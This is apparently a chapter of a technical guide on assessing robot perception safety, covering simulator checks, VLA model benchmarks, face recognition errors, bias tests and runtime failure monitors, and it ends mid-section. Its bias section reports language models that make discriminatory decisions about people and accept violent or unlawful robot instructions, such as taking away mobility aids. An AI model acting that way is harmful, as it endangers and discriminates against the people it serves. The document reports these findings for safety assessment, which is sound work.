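The main risk with generated images is that they do not look like those from the real cameras. Li and colleagues decided against using them because they can look unnatural. However, too few of their real street images showed fog or snow to analyse, and only 277 of those with labelled pedestrians showed rain. Generated images can fill such gaps, but a detector may find generated people too easily if similar images were in its training data, or miss them because of flaws that real images do not have.

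The 2019 version of IEC TS 62998-1 had a mandatory annex on simulation models, including how to verify them. According to IEC, the 2026 draft extends the annex to models used later in a sensor's life and includes a separate part on simulated tests. A manufacturer that relies on simulated tests should therefore be able to show how it checked the simulator.

The most direct way to check the simulator is to recreate real trials in it, with the same posture, clothing, light and path, and compare each real trial with its simulated copy. Comparing only the totals can hide disagreements. For example, the detector might miss 12 people in 200 real trials and 11 in the simulated copies. The two rates are almost the same, but if only three of the misses occur in the same trials, the simulator has failed to predict nine of the 12 real misses. The team should also compare detection distances and confidence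 scores, which can reveal differences even in trials without a miss.

Engineers often adjust a simulator until it matches the results of the real trials they have. They should leave some conditions, such as low sun, out of that adjustment and use the simulator to predict the results before running real trials in those conditions. If the predictions are good, the simulator can help test detection in similar conditions, but not necessarily with a new camera or in a different building.

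A million simulated encounters without a miss would give an upper bound of three in a million on the miss rate in the simulator, but the miss rate in the warehouse could differ from the simulator's by far more than that. The numerical claim about missed people should therefore rest on real trials.

### When confusing two people becomes dangerous

Identity matters for safety when a robot treats people differently, as when a care-home robot hands out medicine. A robot that stops for everyone does not need to know who they are. Recognition software compares a new image with stored ones. It can make a false match, where it accepts two different people as the same person, or a false non-match, where it fails to recognise someone whose image is stored.

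| Task | Effect of a false match | Effect of a false non-match |
|---|---|---|
| Handing out medicine | A resident gets her neighbour's tablets | A resident gets her tablets late |
| Letting trained staff work close to the robot | The robot moves at full speed beside a visitor | The robot slows down for a trained worker |
| Adjusting how it helps someone stand up | The robot pulls too hard on a frail resident | The robot asks a nurse for help |

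In all three tasks, a false match is usually more dangerous than a false non-match. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but causes more false non-matches, so the manufacturer has to report both rates at the threshold the robot uses.

The number of stored people matters as well. If the false match rate for one comparison is 0.1% and the robot compares a visitor with 40 residents, the chance of at least one false match is

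1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 3.9%,

if the comparisons are independent. A rate that looks low for unlocking a phone could therefore be too high for a care home. Relatives who look alike would make the problem worse. Testing every pair among the 40 residents gives 780 comparisons, but they still involve only 40 people, so the 3/n rule does not apply to the 780.

Software must detect a face before it can recognise it, and detection can fail more often for some groups. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled the faces in 16,256 images by perceived sex and ethnicity. Face detection was notably worse for Black people, and leaving them out of the training data increased the disparity more than leaving out any other group. Li and colleagues found no such disadvantage in whole-body detection, so a manufacturer cannot use results for one task as evidence about the other. If the robot does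 not detect a resident's face, it cannot recognise her, and she may wait longer for her medicine than other residents.

The safest design does not reduce anyone's protection based on recognition alone. The care-home robot could check a wristband before handing over tablets, and it could keep the same distance from staff as from visitors. If it is unsure who someone is, it should take the more cautious action. The tests should include people the robot has no record of.

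## Testing robots whose actions are learned directly from images

A vision-language-action (VLA) model outputs movement commands but no record of the people it has detected, so an assessor cannot count missed detections and has to score the robot's movements instead. Even a good score can be misleading, because a robot that pulls its arm back from a worker's hand may have reacted to the hand, to any moving object, or to a shadow on the shelf.

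### A test procedure for VLA models

Suppose a VLA model controls a humanoid that moves boxes from a shelf to a trolley while a worker takes items from the same shelf. The team could test it as follows.

1. The team fixes the task, the instruction, the software version, the robot's starting pose and the worker's movements, then runs the task many times in familiar conditions.
2. It changes one visual factor, such as the camera angle, lighting, background, layout or the worker's clothing, and repeats the same number of runs.
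3. It counts task success, contact with people and near misses separately.
4. It combines the changes that did the most harm and tests them in pairs.

The team has to define a near miss before testing, for example as a gap of less than 10 cm without contact, and measure the gap with tracking cameras on the walls. A padded dummy arm can replace the worker's arm in tests where contact could injure someone. If the robot has a separate safety channel, the team should leave it on and record every time it stops the robot. The stopped runs show that the safety channel worked, but not what the model would have done next.

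The team also needs to count conflicts, meaning times when the worker's arm enters the space the robot is using. The invented results below, from 100 runs in each condition, show why.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Conflicts | Near misses | Contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 92 | 180 | 6 | 0 |
| Low sun | 90 | 178 | 21 | 2 |
| Camera tilted by 10° | 15 | 20 | 3 | 1 |

Low sun hardly affects task success but more than triples near misses, an increase that a manufacturer reporting only completed tasks would not notice. With the camera tilted, the robot usually failed before it reached the shelf, so it seldom came near the worker. It touched the worker once, compared with twice in low sun, but that one contact was 5% of its conflicts, compared with 1.1% in low sun. One contact is weak evidence, but it is a reason to run more trials with the camera tilted.

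To help explain a good result, the team can also move a box through the robot's space instead of a hand, and have the worker hold a hand still in the robot's path. A robot that avoids every moving object but reaches into a motionless hand has learned to avoid movement, so it will not protect someone who is waiting or has fainted.

### LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO

Published tests of VLA models mostly measure task success. Many use LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does household tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from tiny changes in where the objects start. A model can therefore score over 90% largely by repeating movements it has memorised.

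*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed one factor at a time and measured how ten models performed. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each of five models completed.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Lighting | Background | Layout | Robot's starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 31.6 | 4.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 77.1 | 37.2 |
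| OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 72.3 | 43.7 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 70.4 | 6.6 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 34.3 | 50.3 |

Four of these models score between 94% and 98% in the original test, but between 4% and 60% when the camera is moved. The changes included turning the camera by 2° to 10° and moving it up to twice as far away. An assessor who had only the original scores could not have told the models apart. A humanoid's head camera turns and tilts all the time, so the robot's manufacturer should show that the training data covered the full range of head positions.

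Success fell less under new lighting because the models can rely on the camera on the robot's wrist, which mainly shows what is near the gripper. When Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera, success fell almost to zero, but three models still completed between 43% and 67% of tasks when only the camera that views the whole scene was blacked out. High task success therefore does not show that a model uses the wider view, where a person approaching from the side would appear. An assessor can repeat this test by covering the humanoid's head camera. If the robot keeps working at normal speed, it may also keep working when someone walks up.

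Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes. If two changes acted independently, the success rate with both would be

(success with change A × success with change B) / success with no change.

If the effects of moving the camera (59.7% success) and changing the layout (77.1%) were independent, the success rate with both changes would be 59.7 × 77.1 / 97.1, or about 47%. In the tests, success rates under pairs of changes were consistently lower than this kind of calculation predicts. A manufacturer that has tested each change separately therefore cannot calculate from those results how the robot will perform in a building where the lighting, layout and camera angle are all new.

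Training on more varied data helped with some changes. After training on over 20,000 additional successful runs, one version of OpenVLA-OFT completed 92.8% of tasks with a moved camera, up from 55.6%. With a new starting pose, its completion rate rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The additional runs contained the same kinds of change as the test, so the results show that engineers can prepare a model for changes they expect, but not how it would handle changes they didn't anticipate.

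Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and its newer version, π0.5, with 50 runs per task. When they moved the objects in one group of tasks, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time, while OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded. After the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still reached for where it usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. Replacing the instruction with random letters hardly changed the arm's movement.

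If a worker's hand were where the bottle usually is, the same memorised movement could hit it. The benchmarks cannot show whether this would happen, because they contain no people. LIBERO-Plus varies the layout, camera, starting pose, wording of the instruction, lighting, background and image noise. In LIBERO-PRO, a run succeeds if the objects reach the required state within the time limit, regardless of where the arm moves on the way.

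### Results from 2026

Newer models do much better on LIBERO-Plus overall. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reports 87.8% for a newer type of model that also predicts how the scene will change. That is 2.1 percentage points more than π0.5, its strongest competitor, and far above the 53.6% that Fei and colleagues measured for π0. *StarVLA-α* (2026) also reports better results than earlier models after training only on the standard LIBERO tasks.

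The average still hides large weaknesses. The ΔWAM model completed 94.1% of tasks with a new background and 86.8% with new lighting, but only 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with a new layout. The best competitor reached about 76% with a moved camera. Engineers have made models more resistant to the changes that caused the worst failures in 2025, but an assessor should still ask for a separate figure for each change.

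Scores from different papers are not always comparable, because papers can run the same test differently. The full LIBERO-Plus test has 10,030 task variants, including 1,599 that change the camera and 1,142 that change the lighting. *DIVA* (2026) describes the official procedure as one run of each variant with no training on the changed scenes, but *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) used a sample of 1,506 variants, or 15%. For LIBERO-PRO, *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) used 20 runs per task instead of the 50 in the original study. The LIBERO-Plus total also overstates the test's variety, because all 10,030 variants are based on the 40 tasks in the four LIBERO suites.

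The 15% sample did allow a useful comparison, because the researchers ran their new models and the baselines on the same tasks. With a moved camera, one new model completed 31 tasks that its baseline failed but failed 28 that the baseline completed, so the average barely changed. Robot manufacturers should compare new software with the old version run by run in the same way, since workers could otherwise lose protection that the old version provided.

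### HABIT's tests with people

In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained and tested VLA models with a person at the same table as the robot. The robot has two fixed arms, so it does not walk or balance. Operators steered the arms by remote control to record 10,563 demonstrations of 60 tasks, about 164 hours in all. In a third of the tasks, the person and the robot work together directly, for example by handing over a duster. In another third, they do separate jobs in the same space, and in the rest the person directs the robot with gestures such as pointing.

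How operators behaved while recording demonstrations greatly affected whether the robot collided with people. In an early version of a waste-sorting task, the operators held the robot's arms still when a person reached in, and a model trained on those recordings often collided with people. After Song and colleagues told the operators to pull the arms back instead, the model learned to retreat. An assessor should therefore ask how the demonstrators responded when someone came close, which recordings made without people cannot show.

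The researchers chose six tasks for testing and trained two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, on about 200 demonstrations of each task. A run counted as a success only if the robot handled the objects correctly, followed the agreed order or gesture, and touched neither the person nor anything the person was holding. The same person performed all the tests in familiar conditions, with 20 runs per task. π0.5 succeeded in 75.8% of runs on average. Its success rate was lowest for cleaning a shelf, at 45%, and highest for serving a doughnut and for lifting dishes so that the person could lay a napkin, both at 95%.

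Song and colleagues then tested changes in clothing and body shape. In the clothing test, the same person wore two colours that were not in the training data, for ten runs each. In the body-shape test, two new people did ten runs each. The three people were 162 cm tall and 57 kg, 180 cm and 77 kg, and 170 cm and 120 kg. Further tests added a new background or a second person. The results below are for π0.5.

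| Change | Tasks | Runs after the change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing colour | All six | 120 | 75.8% | 65.0% |
| Body shape | All six | 120 | 75.8% | 64.2% |
| Background | Waste sorting | 20 | 65% | 65% |
| Background | Food storage | 20 | 70% | 65% |
| Second person | Waste sorting | 20 | 65% | 65% |

Most of the additional failures with new clothing and body shapes were errors in handling objects, such as dropping them. The exception was that the robot chose the wrong target more often when the person pointing had a different build.

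For the two tasks in which the person and robot do separate jobs, the researchers also watched the videos and counted conflicts. With the familiar person, π0.5 retreated in all 43 conflicts in waste sorting and all 49 in box packing. GR00T N1.6 retreated in 89% of 47 conflicts in waste sorting and 95% of 63 in box packing, failing eight times in total. When two people sorted waste beside the robot, π0.5 avoided a collision in 44 of 46 conflicts. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at the same time, which the training data did not include.

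Task success in waste sorting was 65% with either one or two people, even though the robot collided with someone only in the test with two people. This is the strongest argument for counting contacts separately from task success.

HABIT does not report near misses. A retreat that starts 30 cm from a hand and one that starts 1 cm away both count as yielding, although the second leaves almost no margin for a faster hand or a slower robot. The count also stops at the first failure in each run, so it leaves out conflicts after the robot drops something. An assessor who repeats the test should record the smallest gap in every conflict and continue counting after a failure while it is safe.

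### Why HABIT's losses are smaller

New clothing and body shapes lowered π0.5's score by about 11 percentage points in HABIT, while a moved camera lowered π0's by 78 points in LIBERO-Plus. The drops probably differ mainly because the two studies changed different things. HABIT kept the cameras and the robot's starting pose the same and put the objects back almost exactly where they had been during training. A new shirt changes how part of the image looks, but the arm still has to make the same movement to reach an object. When the camera moves, the object appears in a different part of the image, and a model that has linked image positions to movements will reach for the wrong place.

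The LIBERO-Plus results support this explanation. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 4.7 points when the background changed but 37.4 when the camera moved. HABIT's background test also kept the same table, and Song and colleagues accept that it does not show how the robot would perform in an entirely new place.

Song and colleagues suggest that variety in the training data also helped. This is plausible for clothing, because they changed its colour while recording each task. It is less convincing for body shape, because they trained a separate model for each task and only one of the three people in the test had appeared in that task's recordings. π0.5 is also newer than most of the models in the 2025 tests, which may account for part of the difference.

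The results show that one VLA model coped fairly well with new clothes and a few new people at a familiar table. This is not enough to conclude that VLA models are robust around people, because a humanoid in a warehouse would meet new people, new lighting, new layouts and changing camera angles all at once.

### What the small samples allow

The 65% success rate in waste sorting means 13 successes in 20 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 85%. The measured rate was also 65% with a second person or a new background, but the true rate could have fallen a lot, risen a lot or stayed the same.

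The averages over six tasks are more reliable. If all 120 runs in each condition were independent, the loss would be between about −1 and 22 percentage points for new clothing, and between about 0 and 23 for new body shapes. Both losses are probably real, but their sizes are very uncertain. The body-shape figure also depends on only three people, so it is weak evidence about workers in general and no evidence about children or wheelchair users.

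The same caution applies to the collision results. By the 3/n rule, no collisions in 92 conflicts means that π0.5 could still collide in up to 3.3% of conflicts. But those conflicts came from only 40 runs with one person, and counting runs instead of conflicts gives a more cautious limit of 7.5%. With two people, 2 collisions in 46 conflicts give an upper limit of about 13%. For comparison, the example warehouse robot is allowed to miss at most one kneeling worker in 40,000, or 0.0025%.

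HABIT can still help an assessor choose between two designs. GR00T N1.6 failed to retreat in 8 of 110 conflicts and π0.5 in none of 92, which is reasonable evidence that π0.5 yields more reliably in these two tasks. Showing that either is safe enough would take thousands of conflicts with many different people. A manufacturer will usually find it easier to rely on a separate safety channel and treat the model's own yielding as an extra benefit. Software that raises an alarm when the model is likely to fail can help while the robot is in use, but it needs its own tests.

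### When a robot chooses between people

A robot can avoid every collision and still treat people wrongly. In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (2022), Hundt, Agnew and colleagues tested a simulated robot arm whose software used CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. They put photographs of faces on blocks and gave the robot commands such as "pack the doctor block in the brown box". The photographs didn't show whether anyone was a doctor or a criminal, so the robot had no legitimate basis for choosing.

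The 597 photographs showed people who had agreed to their use in research and had stated their own race and sex. Each trial used two blocks with faces from different groups, and the robot could take up to three actions. Hundt and colleagues tried 62 commands, including jobs, insults, religions and words such as "good" and "criminal".

Averaged over all commands, the robot put blocks showing Black women in the box 11.7 percentage points less often than blocks showing Asian men, the largest gap between any two groups. Of the 28 pairs of groups, 27 differed significantly. The commands included both flattering and insulting descriptions, so the average shows that the robot selected some groups more often, but not that it always selected them for the insulting descriptions.

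The robot took no action in 33% of the trials in which the researchers thought it should refuse. They point out that a robot with its emergency stop pressed would have scored 100%. This supports their point about harm, but it also shows that a robot can score well without recognising improper commands. The robot they tested may have done nothing because it failed to find a matching block. A useful test has to include both commands that the robot should refuse and ordinary ones that it should carry out, with results given for each.

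Several robot systems already used CLIP at the time, but this experiment tested one of them in simulation, so its numbers are now mainly of historical interest. The method is still useful because an assessor can keep the command and scene the same, change only the person, and check whether the robot's choice changes.

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to language models that make decisions for robots. The main comparison used GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. The researchers briefly described a person, listed the robot's options (such as standing close, at a moderate distance or far away), and calculated the probability the model assigned to each. They then repeated the test, changing only the description.

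| Decision | Example of the result |
|---|---|
| How far to trust a co-worker | GPT-3.5 gave low trust to blind and paralysed people |
| What distance a person would prefer | GPT-3.5 chose "far" for autistic people |
| How great a security risk someone is | Mistral 7B rated Palestinian, Muslim and Middle-Eastern people as high risk |
| Whether someone's office is dirty | Mistral 7B gave a higher probability for "Gypsy" than for "Romani", although both words can refer to the same group |

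The trust result could matter for physical safety. Azeem and colleagues based that task on earlier research in which a robot can give a person's commands more or less weight depending on how much it trusts that person. If a warehouse robot worked this way, it might respond less readily when a blind worker told it to stop, and a collision test with sighted workers would not reveal the problem.

The study also tested language models with instructions in ordinary, unrestricted wording. All of them accepted some dangerous, violent or unlawful instructions, including instructions to take away people's mobility aids. A robot could take a customer's walking stick without touching her or coming closer than the permitted distance, and she might then fall. A test that measured only contact and distance would count this as a safe run.

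No robot moved in these experiments, and the results apply only if the robot's software includes personal characteristics in its instructions to the model. GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B are also old, so their outputs are not evidence about the models in current robots. The assessor should find out which personal details the robot's software collects and passes on, then repeat the comparison with the model the manufacturer uses. Tests on the real robot should also measure how close it comes to each person and how quickly it stops when that person tells it to.

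## Monitoring perception while the robot works

Tests before release cover the conditions the manufacturer thought of, and a robot in service will meet others. A runtime monitor is software that checks a model in use and raises an alarm when its output should not be trusted. A person the model misses does not appear in its list of detections, so the monitor needs another source of evidence.

### What a monitor can watch

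| What the monitor watches | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Image novelty | Fog, darkness, a dirty lens, unfamiliar surroundings | A missed person in an image that looks familiar |
| Disagreement between sensors or models | A person whom only one of them registers | A person whom both miss |
| The model's internal activations | Patterns that went with failures in the monitor's training data | Failures that leave a new pattern, or none |
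| Body sensors | Pushes, collisions, slips, a wrong load, a weak motor | A person the robot has not touched |

Activations are the numbers a model calculates between the image and its output. Reading them takes more work than reading the detector's confidence scores, but the scores are a poor guide to missed people. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested monitors on a lidar detector for cars, using 6,019 frames from real drives. It measured each monitor by its AUROC, the chance that the monitor ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen normal case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. A monitor based on the detector's confidence scored 0.436, worse than guessing, probably because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, at least one of which usually gets a high score.

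Image novelty is also a poor sign of detector failure when the surroundings are familiar. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested monitors on 2,693 everyday photographs in which a YOLO detector found 64.3% of the people. Three novelty monitors each rejected the images they flagged as unsafe, but the detector still found at most 65.5% of the people in the remaining images. A novelty monitor could likewise give no warning when the detector misses a worker kneeling in a well-lit, familiar aisle, because nothing about the image as a whole is new.

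Zimmermann and colleagues built a monitor that compares the detector's activations with the output of a second vision model, DINO, and learns which mismatches go with missed people. With the threshold set to reject 5% of the safe images, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the remaining images. The gain was much smaller under distribution shift. In rain, snow and fog, the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%, and across six kinds of unfamiliar image, most of them artistic, it rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion also gives a figure of about 85% for unfamiliar images, which is inconsistent with its results table.

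A laser scanner can also be used to check the person detector. The scanner registers every rack and pallet, and the person detector correctly reports no person at each of them, so a monitor that compared the two directly would raise false alarms constantly. The manufacturer can give the monitor a map of the fixed objects and have it react only to objects that are not on the map. The assessor should then test the monitor with a worker leaning against a rack, because it might treat the worker as part of the rack.

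### Setting the alarm threshold

A monitor produces a score, and engineers have to choose the threshold above which it triggers an alarm. Many recent monitors use conformal calibration, which sets this threshold from successful runs alone. For example, the manufacturer of the warehouse robot might want false alarms in no more than 5% of successful runs.

1. The team records 100 successful runs that it did not use to train the monitor.
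2. It takes the highest score from each run. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes this as simple but conservative.
3. It sorts the 100 scores and calculates which one to use: (100 + 1) × 0.95 = 95.95, rounded up to 96.
4. The monitor raises an alarm whenever a score exceeds the 96th smallest.

If a new successful run resembles the other 100, its highest score is equally likely to land in any of 101 places in the ranking. Five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5/101, or just under 5%. If the robot makes 200 successful runs a shift, the team should expect up to about ten false alarms per shift on average.

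Without the extra 1 in step 3, the team would choose the 95th score, and the chance would rise to 6/101, or 5.9%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out this correction, so it treats its false-alarm level as approximate.

Ten false alarms a shift is also an average over all the sets of 100 runs that the team might have recorded. Any one set can give a threshold that is too low or too high, so the true false-alarm rate would usually lie between about 1.7% and 10%, or 3 to 20 false alarms a shift. Recording more runs narrows this range.

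Some monitors use a threshold that changes during the run, as *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes. This helps if scores normally rise at a certain point, such as when the robot grips a box. The 5% still applies to the run as a whole.

The calibration limits false alarms but not missed failures. A monitor that produced random numbers would meet the 5% false-alarm target and catch only about 5% of failures. An assessor told that a monitor has "a statistical guarantee" should ask whether it covers false alarms or missed failures.

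How the team defines a "successful" run can also undermine the calibration. A robot that fails to detect a kneeling worker may still walk past her without contact and deliver its box. If the team counts this run as a success, it calibrates the monitor to treat a missed person as normal, and a high score from that run may raise the threshold. The team should therefore check the calibration runs against its own tracking cameras and remove every run with a missed person.

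### Why distribution shift breaks the guarantee

The ranking argument assumes that the calibration runs and the new runs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of any result. Each run is then equally likely to score higher than the others. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states its false-alarm limit only for when there is no distribution shift.

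Working robots rarely satisfy that condition. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that data from real robots tend to be correlated over time, and that the data shift when the surroundings or the operator's behaviour changes, hardware wears or sensors drift.

Suppose the team calibrated the warehouse monitor under full lighting and got a threshold of 0.70. At night, half lighting adds 0.15 to the score of every normal run, so any run that would have scored above 0.55 under full lighting triggers an alarm. If 30 of the 100 calibration runs scored above 0.55, the robot will have about 60 false alarms a shift instead of ten.

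Dim light could instead lower the scores, for example by weakening the activations that the monitor reads. Failures would then stay below the threshold and the monitor would not flag them, which is more dangerous.

Calibrating separately for half lighting would help. A 5% target needs at least 19 successful runs, because with 18 the formula sets the threshold at the 19th score, which doesn't exist. But the team can calibrate this way only for conditions it knows about. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* notes that researchers usually calibrate on familiar tasks because they have no runs from unseen ones, and reports that successful runs scored similarly on familiar and unseen tasks. That result is encouraging for the tasks in the study, but it does not restore the guarantee. An assessor should ask for the false-alarm rate on new runs in each declared condition, as well as the 5% target.

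### Monitors inside vision-language-action models

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to make monitors of VLA models more reliable under distribution shift. Their baseline, SAFE, is a small network that reads a VLA model's activations at every step and estimates the risk that the run will fail, which is then compared with a conformal threshold. SAFECAST keeps this design but also uses runs with extra objects or reworded instructions to train the network and set the threshold.

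The researchers tested monitors for π0 and OpenVLA on 2,406 simulated runs from LIBERO-Plus. They also tested monitors on a real Franka robot arm, controlled by π0 or a variant called π0-FAST, as it picked up small objects and put them in a bowl. The real-robot tests added new objects and tasks, clutter, and different lighting and starting poses. F1 in the table combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were right, and 1 is perfect. The results are averages over nine alarm settings.

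| Method | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real arm | π0-FAST, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, alarm on every run | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| F1, SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| F1, SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Ranking score, SAFE | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Ranking score, SAFECAST | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.67 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in every column, but on the real arm with π0, raising an alarm on every run scored a higher F1 than either method. F1 does not count successful runs that correctly raise no alarm, so constant alarms score well when most runs fail. The ranking score is the area under a curve that covers only the alarm settings tried. A value below 0.5 therefore does not mean worse than guessing, and an assessor cannot compare it with the AUROC in other studies.

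Of the four gains in ranking, only the largest, for OpenVLA, was not statistically significant after Rajaprakash and colleagues corrected for the 12 comparisons they made. Extra objects and simple rewording alone generally gave better results than when changes in lighting, table surface and grammar were added. The real-arm data were limited, with only 14 successful runs to calibrate the SAFE monitor for π0, fewer than the 19 that the simple ranking rule needs for a 5% target. The researchers accept that their method does not restore exchangeability.

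All the failures in SAFECAST were failures to handle objects. Missed people were not among them.

Mahato and Ren looked for a signal closer to the moment of failure. In their tests of OpenVLA with a black rectangle over part of the image, they also recorded the model's activations at three of its 32 layers and fitted a simple classifier to recognise the last steps before a failure. As a baseline, they jittered the image slightly several times and measured how much the model's actions varied.

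On failed runs with the rectangle, the best classifier had an AUROC of 0.972, while the baseline scored 0.496, no better than guessing. Without refitting, the same classifier scored 0.689 when the camera image shifted instead. The training and test runs shared tasks, starting positions and a random seed, so the classifier may partly have been matching test runs to training runs. The 0.972 shows that the activations contain a signal, but not that the monitor would detect it in a new run.

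The same monitor raised an average of 3.32 warnings per run with clear images. Some may have been justified, because OpenVLA fails many runs even with clear images. But the main reason for so many warnings is probably the threshold, which Mahato and Ren set at the level that 95% of individual steps stayed below. A run has hundreds of steps, so a small share of high scores is enough for several warnings. At 200 runs a shift, the monitor would raise 664 warnings, compared with about ten for a threshold based on the highest score in each run. If every warning stopped the warehouse robot for 15 seconds, it would lose nearly three hours per shift.

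This study did not test failures to detect people either. It ran entirely in simulation with no people, and the failures were gripping the wrong object, dropping an object, making no progress or running out of time.

### A humanoid monitor that uses body sensors

In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) monitored a real Unitree G1 through sensors that measure its posture and movement. Their software learns from simulation how these readings normally change over time and how much each one varies. During use, it calculates 50 times a second how unlikely the latest readings are. It raises an alarm if one reading, or the average of all of them, goes well beyond the worst value seen during calibration. A second check detects readings outside fixed limits.

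The team calibrated the monitor on three normal one-minute runs, then recorded 15 more normal runs and 63 with a problem, such as a push, a collision, an unexpected load, a failed motor or a delayed signal.

| Monitor | Problem runs detected, out of 63 | False alarms, out of 15 normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 18 | 9 |
| Isolation Forest | 16 | 2 |
| LSTM-VAE | 18 | 2 |
| RAPT | 54 | 1 |
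| RAPT with fixed limits | 56 | 1 |

The first three rows are established methods for detecting anomalies, and RAPT clearly outperformed them on the same recordings. Its false-alarm rate is much less certain, because one false alarm in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 32%. The run with the false alarm lasted ten minutes, far less than a warehouse shift.

RAPT uses camera images only to help explain a failure afterwards, not to raise alarms, so it could not warn before contact that the robot had failed to detect a person. It was not tested on such cases. It could still reduce harm after the robot hits someone. A humanoid that registers an unexpected force on its leg could hold its position instead of moving off as the Cruise taxi did. Munn and colleagues tested collisions, but an assessor would need a separate test with a dummy lying against the robot's feet.

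### Responding to an alarm

An alarm protects people only if the robot responds to it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that engineers specify, for each condition they monitor, the assumption being checked, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who confirms or resolves the event. For the warehouse, one entry might cover the assumption that the camera image is clear enough to find people. The robot would check image contrast ten times a second and, if it fell below the level tested at half lighting, slow to 0.4 m/s within half a second. The shift supervisor would then inspect the lens.

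| Response | When it suits | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | A weak or early sign, such as fading light | The robot still reaches anyone it has not detected |
| Increase distance | Uncertain position of a person the robot has detected | Does nothing for a person missing from the robot's map |
| Ask a person | A problem the robot cannot resolve, such as a covered lens | Takes too long to be the first response |
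| Move to a safe posture | A lasting fault with nobody close by | Takes seconds, and the robot can hit someone on the way down |

Slowing the warehouse robot from 0.8 to 0.4 m/s, with the same reaction and braking times, reduces the protective separation distance only from 2.16 m to 1.98 m. But the slower speed gives the detector more frames before contact and makes an impact less severe.

Increasing the robot's distance from people protects someone the camera has missed only if another sensor triggers the stop. For example, the robot could enlarge its laser scanner's protective field whenever the camera monitor raises an alarm. It would then stop more often near racks, but only while the alarm is active.

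If the robot asks for help, it should first reach a state in which it can wait safely, because a supervisor who takes 30 seconds to look at a screen cannot prevent a collision that is one second away. The manufacturer should also decide what happens if nobody answers.

The robot then needs a rule for starting again. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends checking that the area is clear, the load is stable and the task still makes sense. If the detector missed a person, it cannot be used to check that the area is clear, so the scanner or a human has to confirm that the aisle is empty.

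*RoboMonitor* (2026) describes a system that uses its monitor to trigger recovery on a real robot. It reports 40 trials of a packing task with 18 failures, of which the monitor detected 15 and the robot recovered from 13. No recovery was triggered by mistake. Recovery here meant repairing the task. A robot can often try again after dropping a reel, but this kind of recovery cannot undo a collision with a worker.

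### Warning time and stopping time

An alarm is useful only if it leaves the robot enough time to respond. The warehouse robot needs 0.7 seconds to react and stop, or 2.2 seconds for a controlled descent to its knees. Each RoboMonitor check adds up to 0.2 seconds. In 0.2 seconds the worker and the robot come 0.56 m closer, which would raise the protective separation distance from 2.16 m to 2.72 m. Waiting for a second check to confirm the first would add another 0.56 m.

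A monitor that predicts failures could recover this time. Yatbaz and colleagues trained versions of their monitor to predict whether the detector would miss something 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 seconds later, with AUROCs of 0.697, 0.687 and 0.668 respectively. If these were true warning times, 1.5 seconds would be enough for the stop, but only the 2.5-second version would leave enough time for the descent. However, many misses persist. If the detector has already lost a pedestrian and still misses her 1.5 seconds later, the prediction counts as correct even though it gave no advance warning. The researchers acknowledge that their results do not measure the time before a miss begins.

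Frequent alarms also make warning times look better than they are. In tests with the black rectangle where the robot responded to warnings by pausing briefly, the best monitor in the OpenVLA study warned 182 steps before the recorded failure. But it also gave about ten warnings per run, so one was likely to come early regardless of what the monitor had detected.

Failures that trigger no alarm can also distort the average detection time. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) defines detection time as the first moment the score passes the threshold, and treats it as infinite if the score never does. A manufacturer that averages only the failures its monitor caught leaves out the worst cases. The assessor should ask how often, among all the people the robot failed to detect, the alarm came at least 0.7 seconds before the robot would have reached them.

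No monitor can warn that far ahead about a worker who steps out from between two racks, because she does not appear in the earlier images.

### Needless stops and missed alarms

Lowering the threshold catches more failures but causes more false alarms. This trade-off can be steep, as it was for the best monitor in the study by Yatbaz and colleagues. The detector missed at least one road user in 15% of the test frames. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

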